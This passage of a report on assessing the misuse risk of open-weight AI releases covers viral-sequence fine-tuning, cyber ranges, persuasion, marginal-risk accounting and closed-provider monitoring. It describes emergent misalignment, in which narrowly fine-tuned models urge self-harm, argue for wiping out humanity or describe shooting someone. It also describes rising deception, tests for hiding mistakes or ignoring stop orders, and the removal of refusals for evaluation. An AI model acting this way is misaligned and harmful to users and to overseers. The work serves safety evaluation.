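| Trained on human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's performance on the viruses in the training set, but helped much less with other viruses, where the difference from the control was not statistically significant. An assessor who tested the model only on the training viruses would have badly overestimated its ability with new ones.

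Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although its training data did not include that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the original model and the control did no better than guessing. An existing specialized tool scored 0.8.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) presents BioRiskEval, which tests how well a model can model viral sequences, predict the effects of mutations, and predict how deadly influenza strains are in mice. Wei and colleagues also used Evo 2, and varied how closely the test viruses were related to the training viruses. When they held out one species and trained the model on its close relatives, it took less than an hour of computing on one processor for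 the model to handle the missing species as well as it handled familiar, harmless DNA. When they held out a whole genus, the next larger group, even much longer training reduced perplexity by only about 20% in one virus family and did not reduce it significantly in the other.

How well a fine-tuned model handles an "unseen" virus therefore depends on how different that virus is from those in the training data. Assessors should test close and distant relatives of the viruses in the training data separately. Results for close relatives apply to an attacker who can get data on similar viruses, while results for distant relatives come closer to showing whether the model could help with something new.

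Fine-tuning raised the average correlation between the model's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, roughly the level of a comparable model whose training data included such viruses. Wei and colleagues got almost the same result without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to the original model's internal activity. The developers had excluded viral data from training, which made the ability harder to see in the model's output but did not remove all of it, so assessors should also examine the internal activity.

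The same method gave a correlation of up to 0.46 for deadliness. The researchers' figure for Llama 3.1, a chatbot not trained on DNA sequences, was about 0.26, so part of the score may reflect simple patterns in the data. Wei and colleagues consider Evo 2's abilities too limited to exploit easily for harm.

Perplexity is also a weak guide to danger. *ViroBench* (2026) compared 66 models and found that the sequences to which a model assigns high probability are not necessarily those that would work biologically. Black and colleagues say that a model that predicts poorly on average might worry them more than a better one if the poorer model occasionally produced a working and very unfamiliar design. They call for tests sensitive enough to rule a harm out, but did not test what their own fine-tuned model could generate.

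This kind of fine-tuning now takes less skill than it did. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the Evo 2 experiment with an AI coding agent. It took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. The improvement on unseen viruses was again not statistically significant. The speed was partly due to published training code that the original team did not have. Righetti and colleagues think the present risk from Evo 2 is low because better public models exist, but assessors should no longer assume that only computational biologists can fine-tune such a model.

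### Cyber operations

Most of the knowledge needed to break into a network is available online. Attackers more often struggle to find a flaw in the particular system, turn it into a working attack and carry out many steps without being noticed. Fine-tuning could teach a model about a type of software, or make it less likely to give up or use its tools incorrectly.

Capture-the-flag challenges and exploit benchmarks test separate skills, while cyber ranges test whether a model can combine them. Every model OpenAI tested in 2025 failed the company's ranges, but newer open-weight models make progress on harder ones. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the most capable American models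 reached step 28.5.

Small improvements in reliability compound over 32 steps. If every step succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of completing all 32 is p³². A p of 93% gives about one success in ten, as with K3, while 98.7% gives about two in three, close to the best closed models. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why training that corrects a few common mistakes could matter more than new knowledge about hacking. OpenAI's training on short puzzles did not achieve this with gpt-oss. Training on whole attacks might, but the K3 evaluation did not include a fine-tuned version.

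Human comparisons are weaker here than in biology. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, but that figure doesn't show how many experts would finish it. OpenAI had only expected human scores for its cyber tests, not measured ones. The Last Ones also has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target. Completing it therefore shows that a model could attack a small, poorly defended network, but not whether it could attack a better-defended one.

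### Persuasion

Propagandists and fraudsters are limited by the time it takes to write to people individually, the languages they can write in and their access to an audience. A model saves them most of the writing time. Fine-tuning could make the model more convincing, because a trainer can reward it for writing text that changes people's answers, and this training needs no hazardous data. Fine-tuning won't give them the social media accounts or followers they need to reach an audience.

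The natural test of persuasion is a randomized experiment. Participants state their view on a subject before and after a conversation. They are randomly assigned to talk to the fine-tuned model, the released model, a skilled human persuader, or a model discussing something unrelated. If views move by an average of 9 points on a 100-point scale after talking to the fine-tuned model and by 2 points after the unrelated conversation, the fine-tuned model's effect is 7 points. The human persuader's effect, measured the same way, is the baseline.

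Assessors should ask participants for their opinions again some weeks later, since opinions can drift back, and count the model's false claims, since it might persuade by making things up. Using language models to simulate the audience is cheaper than paying participants, but training against them may produce a model that is good at persuading other models but not necessarily people. Paid participants listen more patiently than most people online, so even a good experiment may overstate the effect of a real campaign.

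### Abuse imagery

A developer of an image model has to consider sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. Making them takes little knowledge or skill, and fine-tuning is a large part of the threat. Many people legitimately use small adapters to teach an image model a style or a person's face, and abusers can use the same technique.

Making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, even for a test, so assessors can't fine-tune a model to produce them and count the results. They have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check the training data against child-protection organizations' lists of known abuse images. They can also test whether the model produces sexual images of consenting or fictional adults and, if the developer has removed that ability, how much lawful fine-tuning it takes to restore it. They should compare the model with image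 models that people can already download, because human skill is not a useful baseline.

The lawful substitute tests measure the prohibited ability only indirectly. A model that does badly on them is probably harder to misuse, but the assessors should report the result as indirect evidence and leave direct tests to organizations with legal authority to run them.

### Autonomy and loss of control

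A model could also cause harm by acting for a long time without effective supervision, whether or not anyone intended it. The two abilities that matter most here are speeding up AI research, including work on the model's own successors, and keeping itself running by obtaining money, computers or copies of its weights.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Wallace and colleagues list five tests for this, covering freelance programming, reproducing research papers, OpenAI's own code changes, its engineering interviews and software repairs. All five date from 2025 or earlier, so an assessor in late 2026 would need harder ones. METR instead measures tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them, and estimates the task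 length at which the model fails half the time.

The limiting factor is again reliability over long tasks. Fine-tuning could improve this reliability and also change how the model behaves while it works, for example by rewarding it for finishing a task without asking permission. Because a test of ability alone would not detect such changes, assessors should also put the fine-tuned model in simulated situations where it could hide a mistake or ignore an instruction to stop, and compare its behavior with that of the released version.

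### When narrow training makes a model behave badly more widely

Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behavior that nobody trained the model to produce. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It advised users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It goes further than a loss of refusals because the model can give harmful answers even to innocent questions.

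The effect is real but less consistent than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues' best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions they picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

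The researchers found the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open-weight models showed it in both training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run, and the rest, including gpt-oss, showed it in neither. It also tended to appear late in training. By the last point before it appeared, the models had already learned 93% of the task on average. A careful company could therefore avoid the problem by stopping training early, but many customers will never check for it.

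Different training data can produce very different behavior. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Domingues and colleagues tried 13 datasets on eight open-weight models and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training. For nearly every dataset, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

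Their score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate of a behavior before training and r′ is the rate afterwards. It measures the share of the possible worsening that occurred. For example, a score of 0.4 means that a behavior with an initial rate of 50% rose to 70%. Averaged over behaviors and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Deception rose in every model, though hardly at all in Qwen3.8 27B, while help with weapons changed the least overall.

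Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, who had trained on insecure code and used larger models. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect damage to its general abilities. Qwen's near-zero score may also have a technical cause, because the adapters reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Training all the weights might give a worse result. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination only once.

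A single overall rate can hide differences in individual behaviors. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Small features of the training data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but the effect came largely from a difference in answer length. Studies reviewed in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that some attempted remedies leave bad behavior that appears only with certain prompts.

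If assessors already fine-tune the model on ordinary tasks to check whether it accidentally stops refusing harmful requests, they can extend that test to emergent misalignment by adding narrow datasets with careless or wrong answers, and corrected versions of the same data as controls. They should repeat each run, test at several points during training, and use both unrelated prompts and prompts that resemble the training data. They should also score each behavior separately and include a control test of general ability.

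## How much risk does the release add to what is already available?

Even if fine-tuning makes a model dangerous in one of these fields, the marginal risk of releasing it depends on what attackers could already use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk, and its definition covers releases that reduce a risk as well as those that increase it. Researchers still disagree about what to compare a model with and whether a long series of small increases in risk is acceptable.

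### Six steps for judging added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework that later work on marginal risk often cites. For each kind of misuse, an assessor should:

1. identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources;
2. establish how large the risk already is without open models;
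3. describe the existing defenses, both technical and legal;
4. gather evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defenses;
5. consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The results of worst-case fine-tuning belong in the fourth step, but they are not enough to complete it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an open model that provides accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The same information is already on the public internet.

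They worked through two cases, which the table condenses:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools; one bot made over 100,000 images |
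| Existing defenses | Scanning, patching, layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Removal by online platforms, but little control over the software |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real cases, often with models fine-tuned to depict a particular person |
| Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on ordinary devices |
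| Main assumption | Better models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defense | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

On this evidence, they judged the added risk to be low for software flaws and considerable for the images. Two years later, the assumption behind the judgment on software flaws looks much weaker. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. An assessor today would have to reconsider how much risk a release adds for software flaws.

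Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six studies established by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, though the studies were not necessarily wrong. The framework does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or the drawbacks of withholding one, and it covers only threats that somebody has thought of.

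### The added risk as a formula

The six steps supply the ingredients of a quantity that assessors can write down. For each class of attacker i, let N be the number who try in a year, p their chance of success with the new model available, q their chance without it, and H the harm from one success. Then

added risk = Σ Nᵢ × (pᵢ − qᵢ) × Hᵢ.

Here is an invented example for cyberattacks:

| Attackers | Number a year | Success without the model | Success with it | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
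|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2,000 | 1% | 3% | $0.2 million | $8 million |
| Skilled criminals | 100 | 20% | 26% | $2 million | $12 million |
| State groups | 5 | 80% | 81% | $50 million | $2.5 million |

The release triples the novices' chance of success and raises the skilled criminals' chance by less than a third, but the criminals account for more of the added harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

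A release can also change how many people attempt an attack. If 1,000 more novices try because the model makes it look easy, the harm from novices rises from $4 million a year to $18 million, so the release adds $14 million a year instead of $8 million.

Nobody can fill in such a table with confidence. Casper and colleagues point out that the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track, so N is uncertain even after a release. Test scores are also only indirect evidence of p − q. The formula still helps assessors find where they disagree. Two assessors who accept the same test scores may disagree about the risk because one is thinking of thousands of novices and the other of a few states that need little help.

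### Which alternatives to compare with

The value of q depends on what the attacker would use if the developer kept the model back. Developers do not agree on this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds them comparing their models variously with human performance, with the state of the world at an earlier date, with their own previous model and with competitors' models. For an open-weight release, three comparisons matter most:

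- **The internet and human experts.** This comparison estimates everything that AI adds, including what earlier models have already contributed.
- **Existing open models as published.** This estimates what the release adds for someone who would use a rival model exactly as it comes.
- **Existing open models after the same fine-tuning.** This estimates what the release adds for someone able to retrain a model, or to download one that others have retrained.

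If assessors fine-tune the candidate to test the worst case, they should compare it with existing open models fine-tuned the same way, because an attacker could fine-tune those too. Suppose the candidate scores 62 on a hazardous-biology test after fine-tuning, and the best existing open model scores 58 as published. The candidate seems to add risk. But if the existing model scores 63 after the same fine-tuning, the candidate no longer seems to add any.

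OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so its comparison overstated that model's lead, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model. To get some idea of what rival models could do with more help, Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool apparently built on DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Testing the tool was easier than fine-tuning R1, but it was an imperfect substitute because Perplexity had not trained it to be good at dangerous biology.

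A developer eager to release could understate the added risk by working harder on the rival model than on its own. For a fair comparison, both models need the same budget, training data, tools and number of attempts, with refusals removed from both. Assessors also need to search for good training settings separately for each model, because settings that suit one may damage another. This gets expensive if there are many rivals, so assessors could screen them with light fine-tuning and then fine-tune only the best two or three thoroughly. An independent evaluator could save everyone money by keeping a set of fine-tuned comparison models and testing each new candidate against them.

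A developer could also compare the release with closed models, although what an attacker can get from them depends on the provider's safeguards. It is safer to leave out models that rivals have not yet released, because planned releases also get delayed and cancelled. If a comparable model would appear in three months, an early release would add only three months of extra risk, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that such reasoning could lead every company to behave recklessly, partly because each expects the others to.

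### When two scores are too close to call

In the example above, a point or four points decided whether the candidate seemed to add risk. Few tests are precise enough for that. If two models each answer n independent questions and both score near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n).

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way. It has three questions on each of 52 protocols. A model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three wrong, so the test provides less information than 156 unrelated questions would. For the comparison with experts, Wallace and colleagues used one question from each protocol, which increases the margin to about 19 points.

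Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a release adds no risk. If the candidate's true lead were 8 points, a test with 156 independent questions would fail to find a significant difference about 70% of the time. The usual method also gives a developer that wants to find no difference a reason to use a small test, because smaller tests are less likely to detect one.

Assessors can avoid this by stating beforehand how large an increase they would accept and requiring evidence that the true increase is smaller. Drug trials use the same method to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. If the accepted margin is 5 points, the candidate passes only if the upper end of the 95% interval for its lead is below 5. A lead of 1 point with an interval from −2 to 4 would pass, but the same lead with an interval from −10 to 12 would not. Because a noisy test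 makes passing harder, the developer has a reason to fund a more precise one.

Evaluators have to base the margin on a judgment about harm, such as how much 5 more points on the test would raise a novice's chance of success, because it cannot be derived from statistics.

Pairing the results by question makes the comparison more precise at no extra cost. Both models answer the same questions, and many are easy or hard for both of them, so the assessors can concentrate on the questions where the models differ. Take these invented results on 156 questions:

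| | Rival correct | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate correct | 60 | 22 |
| Candidate wrong | 20 | 54 |

The candidate answered 82 questions correctly and the rival 80, a lead of 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of the lead is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of questions, b is the number only the candidate answered correctly, and c is the number only the rival answered correctly. Here it is 4.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −7 to 9. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would have widened the interval to between −10 and 12.

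Even the narrower interval extends above the 5-point margin. If the two models are equally good and disagree as often as in this table, the assessors would need roughly 850 questions for an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below 5 points. Without pairing, they would need nearly 1,600. Few dangerous-capability tests are that large, because experts have to write the questions. A developer with a small test should therefore state the size of the increase it could not rule out, which here is 9 points. Calling a model "comparable to existing open-weight models", as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, leaves readers to guess how large a difference the tests could have missed.

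### How equal scores can hide added risk

The table of paired answers also contains 22 questions that the candidate got right and the rival got wrong. Someone with both models and a way to recognize a good answer could solve 102 questions, instead of the 80 that the rival solves alone. Some of the 22 will be due to luck, which the assessors can check by running the rival several more times. The rest reflect abilities that the release adds, even though the two models' total scores are almost equal. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a model no better than its rivals can still increase risk, partly because people can combine models with slightly different strengths.

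Size and price also matter, because a model that more groups can afford to run can add risk even if it scores no higher than an existing one. Suppose that either of two models would double an attacking group's chance of success, from 1% to 2%. The existing model is so large that only 200 groups can afford to run it, while the candidate is small enough for 5,000. If all 5,000 groups try, the release brings the improvement to 4,800 more groups and leads to 48 more successful attacks.

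Assessors can report the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. If a large model and a small one both succeed in a tenth of attempts, at $20 and 50 cents per attempt, a success costs $200 with the large model and $5 with the small one. The figure is most useful for tasks such as hacking, where the attacker can tell whether an attempt has worked. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory, so a model that makes things up less often could be much more useful to an attacker than its score suggests. Wallace and colleagues say their comparison did not measure how often models make things up, or how easily people can run and fine-tune them.

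Some harms also grow with the number of users, whatever the model's abilities. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice and responses that encourage suicide. A popular model can cause more of this harm than an equally flawed one with few users. Thinking Machines was right that finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient".

### Should a model that adds nothing be blocked?

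A candidate may be no cheaper or easier to use than a model anyone can download, and precise tests may confirm that it is no more capable after equal fine-tuning. Withholding it would then hurt only legitimate users, because attackers would use the other model. A rule that blocked its release anyway would bind only developers careful enough to follow it, and could mean that more of the available models come from developers who test less.

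Thinking Machines reasoned this way about Inkling, adding that defenders were already contending with models at or above its level. A precedent is the GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art. Marginal risk is also easier to assess, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating their absolute probability, but assessors can often tell which of two models is more capable.

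The precedent supports a stricter rule than developers may want, because a transport regulator compares a new system with one that society already accepts. A developer that compares its model with the most dangerous one available may be using a baseline that nobody has judged acceptable. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also doubt that companies can measure one another's models reliably. If a company overestimates how dangerous a rival's model is, it will underestimate the risk that its own release adds.

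### How small increases add up

A more serious problem appears when many developers use the same reasoning one after another. Suppose that experts regard a score of 65 on some test as the point at which a model gives novices serious help with a weapon. The best open model scores 50, and the rule is that a new model may score at most 5 points more than the best one already available. Five developers then release models in turn:

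| Release | Score | Increase over the best existing model | Increase over the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| E | 70 | 4 | 20 |

All five follow the rule, and D crosses the danger point. With a release every three months, this takes a year. No developer has added more than 4 points, an increase that a test with 156 questions would usually miss.

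The same arithmetic applies to the chance of a disaster. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing one, as in a similar example from a discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*. With two developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 96%, and a third raises it to 99.2%. Each developer can truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points, although all three are extremely dangerous, and that figure shrinks as the others become more reckless.

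Some company policies already include such comparisons. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The researchers say standards could slip if small increases in risk accumulate unnoticed, or if one company drops its safeguards and prompts many others to do the same at once.

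**Fixed thresholds** are the simplest remedy. If the limit is 65 regardless of what else is available, D and E cannot go ahead. But once someone ignores the limit and puts a model that scores 66 on the internet, holding everyone else to 65 does little to stop attackers. Tse and colleagues also argue that the same ability may be tolerable in a society with strong defenses and intolerable in one without them, so even a fixed threshold needs occasional review. A developer should not be able to raise it merely because a competitor has exceeded it.

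**A frozen baseline** compares the release with what was available at a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as one limited to 2023 technology, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. In the table, an allowance of 10 points over the original 50 would stop C. Uplift trials can use such a baseline directly, as Hong and colleagues did with their internet-only control group. The weakness is that this method attributes the whole increase since the baseline date to the new model, even if it is identical to one already released. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, so Alaga and Chen ask developers at least to make their choice clear.

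**Cumulative accounting** would give all developers a shared allowance. Each release that raised the best available score would use part of it, and a model that only matched the best would use none, unless it was cheaper or easier to misuse. With an allowance of 15 points, A, B and C would use 12, and D would have to wait. This is the most direct solution, but it requires a body that can see every developer's results and stop any release that would exceed the allowance. It would also set off a race among developers to use the allowance. Tse and colleagues propose a weaker measure, a periodic review by developers of whether the trend across releases has changed the appropriate threshold.

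The table gives a strong reason not to use the latest model as the only baseline, but it does not show that blocking an exact equivalent of an available model would protect anyone. A workable rule could set a fixed threshold with one narrow exception. A developer whose model crosses the threshold could release it only after showing, with equal fine-tuning and a strict margin, that people can already download a model at least as dangerous. This rule would block D, because the highest earlier score was 62.

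If another company then released a model scoring 66, other developers could release models that scored as high. One reckless company would still have lowered the standard for everyone, but the standard would fall no further as long as every later developer compared its model with that company's release and not with the latest model to follow it. Wallace and colleagues relied heavily on marginal risk in their own case for releasing gpt-oss, but they also say that developers should consider absolute risk, so that a series of small increases does not add up to High or Critical capability.

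### When to repeat the comparison

Any comparison made before release goes out of date. Tse and colleagues, writing for the safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, recommend what they call delta evaluation triggers. A developer should retest the affected parts of its assessment after a material change in any of the following:

- the training data;
- the methods used in the later stages of training;
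- the model's architecture;
- its ability to use tools or act as an agent;
- the way it is released.

Under the last of these, for example, a developer that had offered a model only through an API would have to assess it again before publishing the weights. The aim is to prevent developers from relying by default on an assessment of an earlier version.

All five triggers concern the developer's own model, but what other people do can also change the comparison. A rival may release a stronger model, which lowers the marginal risk of the developer's next candidate without making anyone safer. A new training method may improve the published model more than its rivals, or someone may compress it enough to run on a laptop. Defenders may also fix the weakness that made an ability dangerous. Adding these events to the list would be sensible, as would repeating the comparison at fixed intervals in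 case nobody notices them.

Assessors should keep the fine-tuned comparison models, the training recipe and a private set of questions so that they can repeat the assessment later. They can then run old and new models on the same test and measure the change since the original baseline. If they replace both the test and the comparison models each time, they will learn how the newest model compares with other current models, but not how much all of them have changed since the baseline.

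## How does released access compare with access to a closed model through an API?

Many people who could not download a new open-weight model would use a closed one instead. In their case, the risk a release adds depends on how much help they could have got from a service such as Claude or ChatGPT. The best closed services run stronger models than anyone can download, but their providers refuse requests, filter answers, watch for misuse and ban accounts. An attacker who uses published weights has a weaker model but faces none of these obstacles.

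To compare an open model fairly with a closed one, assessors have to count both ability and safeguards. A developer that looks only at ability will usually find that its open model adds no risk because a closed model is more capable, while a critic who looks only at safeguards will usually find the open model more dangerous.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Assessors should choose one attacker and one goal, then keep the attacker's skill, money, time and software the same for both models. Fixing the total spending is better than fixing the number of attempts, because the models differ so much in price. The assessors can then compare how often the attacker succeeds, what a success costs, how likely someone is to notice in time, and whether anyone can withdraw the attacker's access.

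An attack can cost much less with an open-weight model than with a closed one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, gives the price of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network. At advertised prices, it was about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could buy one run with Opus or 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the extra runs would help little if the model got stuck at the same point each time. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

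Those prices are for the developers' own services, where the developer can still see the requests. An attacker who wants privacy has to buy or rent hardware, which reduces the saving. Companies that host open-weight models can add their own filters and monitoring, but an attacker can choose a host that doesn't.

When an attacker runs a model privately, the model's developer cannot see the misuse, but others may still detect it. A company may notice someone breaking into its network, or a supplier may question an order for laboratory materials. These chances of detection are much the same whichever model the attacker uses, so the comparison should focus on how much a closed provider adds to them. A closed provider can also cut off a user or withdraw a model, which is impossible once the weights are public.

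### Short questions and long projects

A provider's safeguards may do little against someone who needs one answer and a lot against someone who needs hundreds. Suppose an attack takes k requests, and at each one the provider has a chance b of stopping the attacker. If the closed model would succeed with probability s when nothing interfered, the attacker's chance of success on a single account is

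s × (1 − b)^k.

The table uses made-up values of 70% for s and 1% for b, and assumes that an open model succeeds 30% of the time after worst-case fine-tuning:

| Task | Closed model without safeguards | Closed model as customers get it | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 requests | 70% | 67% | 30% |
| 200 requests | 70% | 9% | 30% |

The attacker does better with the closed service on the short task, so releasing the open model adds little risk. On the long task, the release raises the attacker's best chance of success from 9% to 30%, unless a similar open model is already available.

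The answer depends heavily on b. If the provider stopped only one request in a thousand, an attacker using the closed service would have a 57% chance of completing the long task, and releasing the weights would again add little. The formula is also too simple, because it ignores that some requests are more suspicious than others and that a banned attacker may open a new account.

Outsiders rarely know b, and ordinary proxy tests don't measure it because their harmless questions trigger few safeguards. To measure the safeguards, assessors would have to send realistic harmful requests to the service as customers get it, and record how much useful help they received before the provider blocked them. They would need the provider's permission, which a competitor is unlikely to get. A government institute or an independent evaluator has a better chance.

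### Why a closed model without refusals is an upper bound

When developers compare an open model with a closed one, they often remove the closed model's refusals first, as OpenAI did with o3. The resulting score corresponds to the "without safeguards" column in the table. It is an upper bound on the help that customers who can only send prompts can get from the closed model, provided that removing the refusals did not damage the model and the assessors brought out its full ability.

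The upper bound is useful for judging absolute risk, which is how OpenAI used o3, but it is misleading when a developer assumes attackers can already reach it. On the 200-request task, the open model is 21 points above what an attacker could get from the closed service, even though it is 40 points below the closed model without safeguards. The stronger the closed provider's safeguards, the more this mistake leads the developer to underestimate the risk of an open release.

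In a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on a test of exploit development, while K3 scored 32.2%. The 44-point gap is good evidence that K3 is less capable, but poor evidence that its release gave attackers nothing new, because they could not use the American models in the form that scored 76.2%. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so anyone with the weights could expect roughly the performance that the evaluators measured.

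Scoring below the best closed models of 2026 is much weaker evidence that a model's absolute risk is low than the comparison with o3 was in 2025, because some of the newer closed models are dangerous enough that their developers restrict what customers can do with them.

Assessors should report two closed-model scores, one without safeguards and one for the service as customers get it. If they can measure only the first, they should use it to judge absolute risk and not claim that it shows what attackers could already do.

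### What monitoring caught in 2026

Closed providers don't stop all misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed recent account of what a provider can and can't catch. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI for much of the operation, from building target lists to sorting stolen data. Anthropic could see enough of this activity to identify the targets, disrupt the operation, strengthen its safeguards and share intelligence with authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have seen none of this activity.

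But the group had already done serious damage. In one intrusion, it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In separate cases, criminals stole AI access keys from their victims and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In one breach, they went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours. A provider that takes days to notice misuse can't prevent an attack that fast, though it may prevent later ones.

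Monitoring has more time to work in biology, where a project can take months. The report includes five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could help someone develop biological weapons, and Anthropic banned the accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In May, one scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* explains that such research can be legitimate and lead to vaccines. The scientists had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, and Anthropic remained unsure of their aims.

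These cases show what monitoring can catch, but not what share of misuse it catches. The number of banned accounts doesn't show this either. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But it can ban people for breaking any of several policies, including its rules on supported regions, so most of the bans may have been unrelated to dangerous abilities.

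Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, all the misuse that Anthropic describes involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos can do on harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may also have avoided Mythos for other reasons, or Anthropic may have missed some who used it. Still, assessors who want to compare a released model with what attackers use now should test models such as Opus, with their safeguards on, as well as the most capable closed model.

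Safeguards also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its servers. A full comparison would count both the attacks and the legitimate work that a closed provider blocks.

### Fine-tuning a model that the provider keeps

Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads training data, the provider trains a private version on its own computers, and the customer uses that version through the API. The customer can change the model's behavior much more than with prompts alone, but the provider can still monitor what the customer does and stop it.

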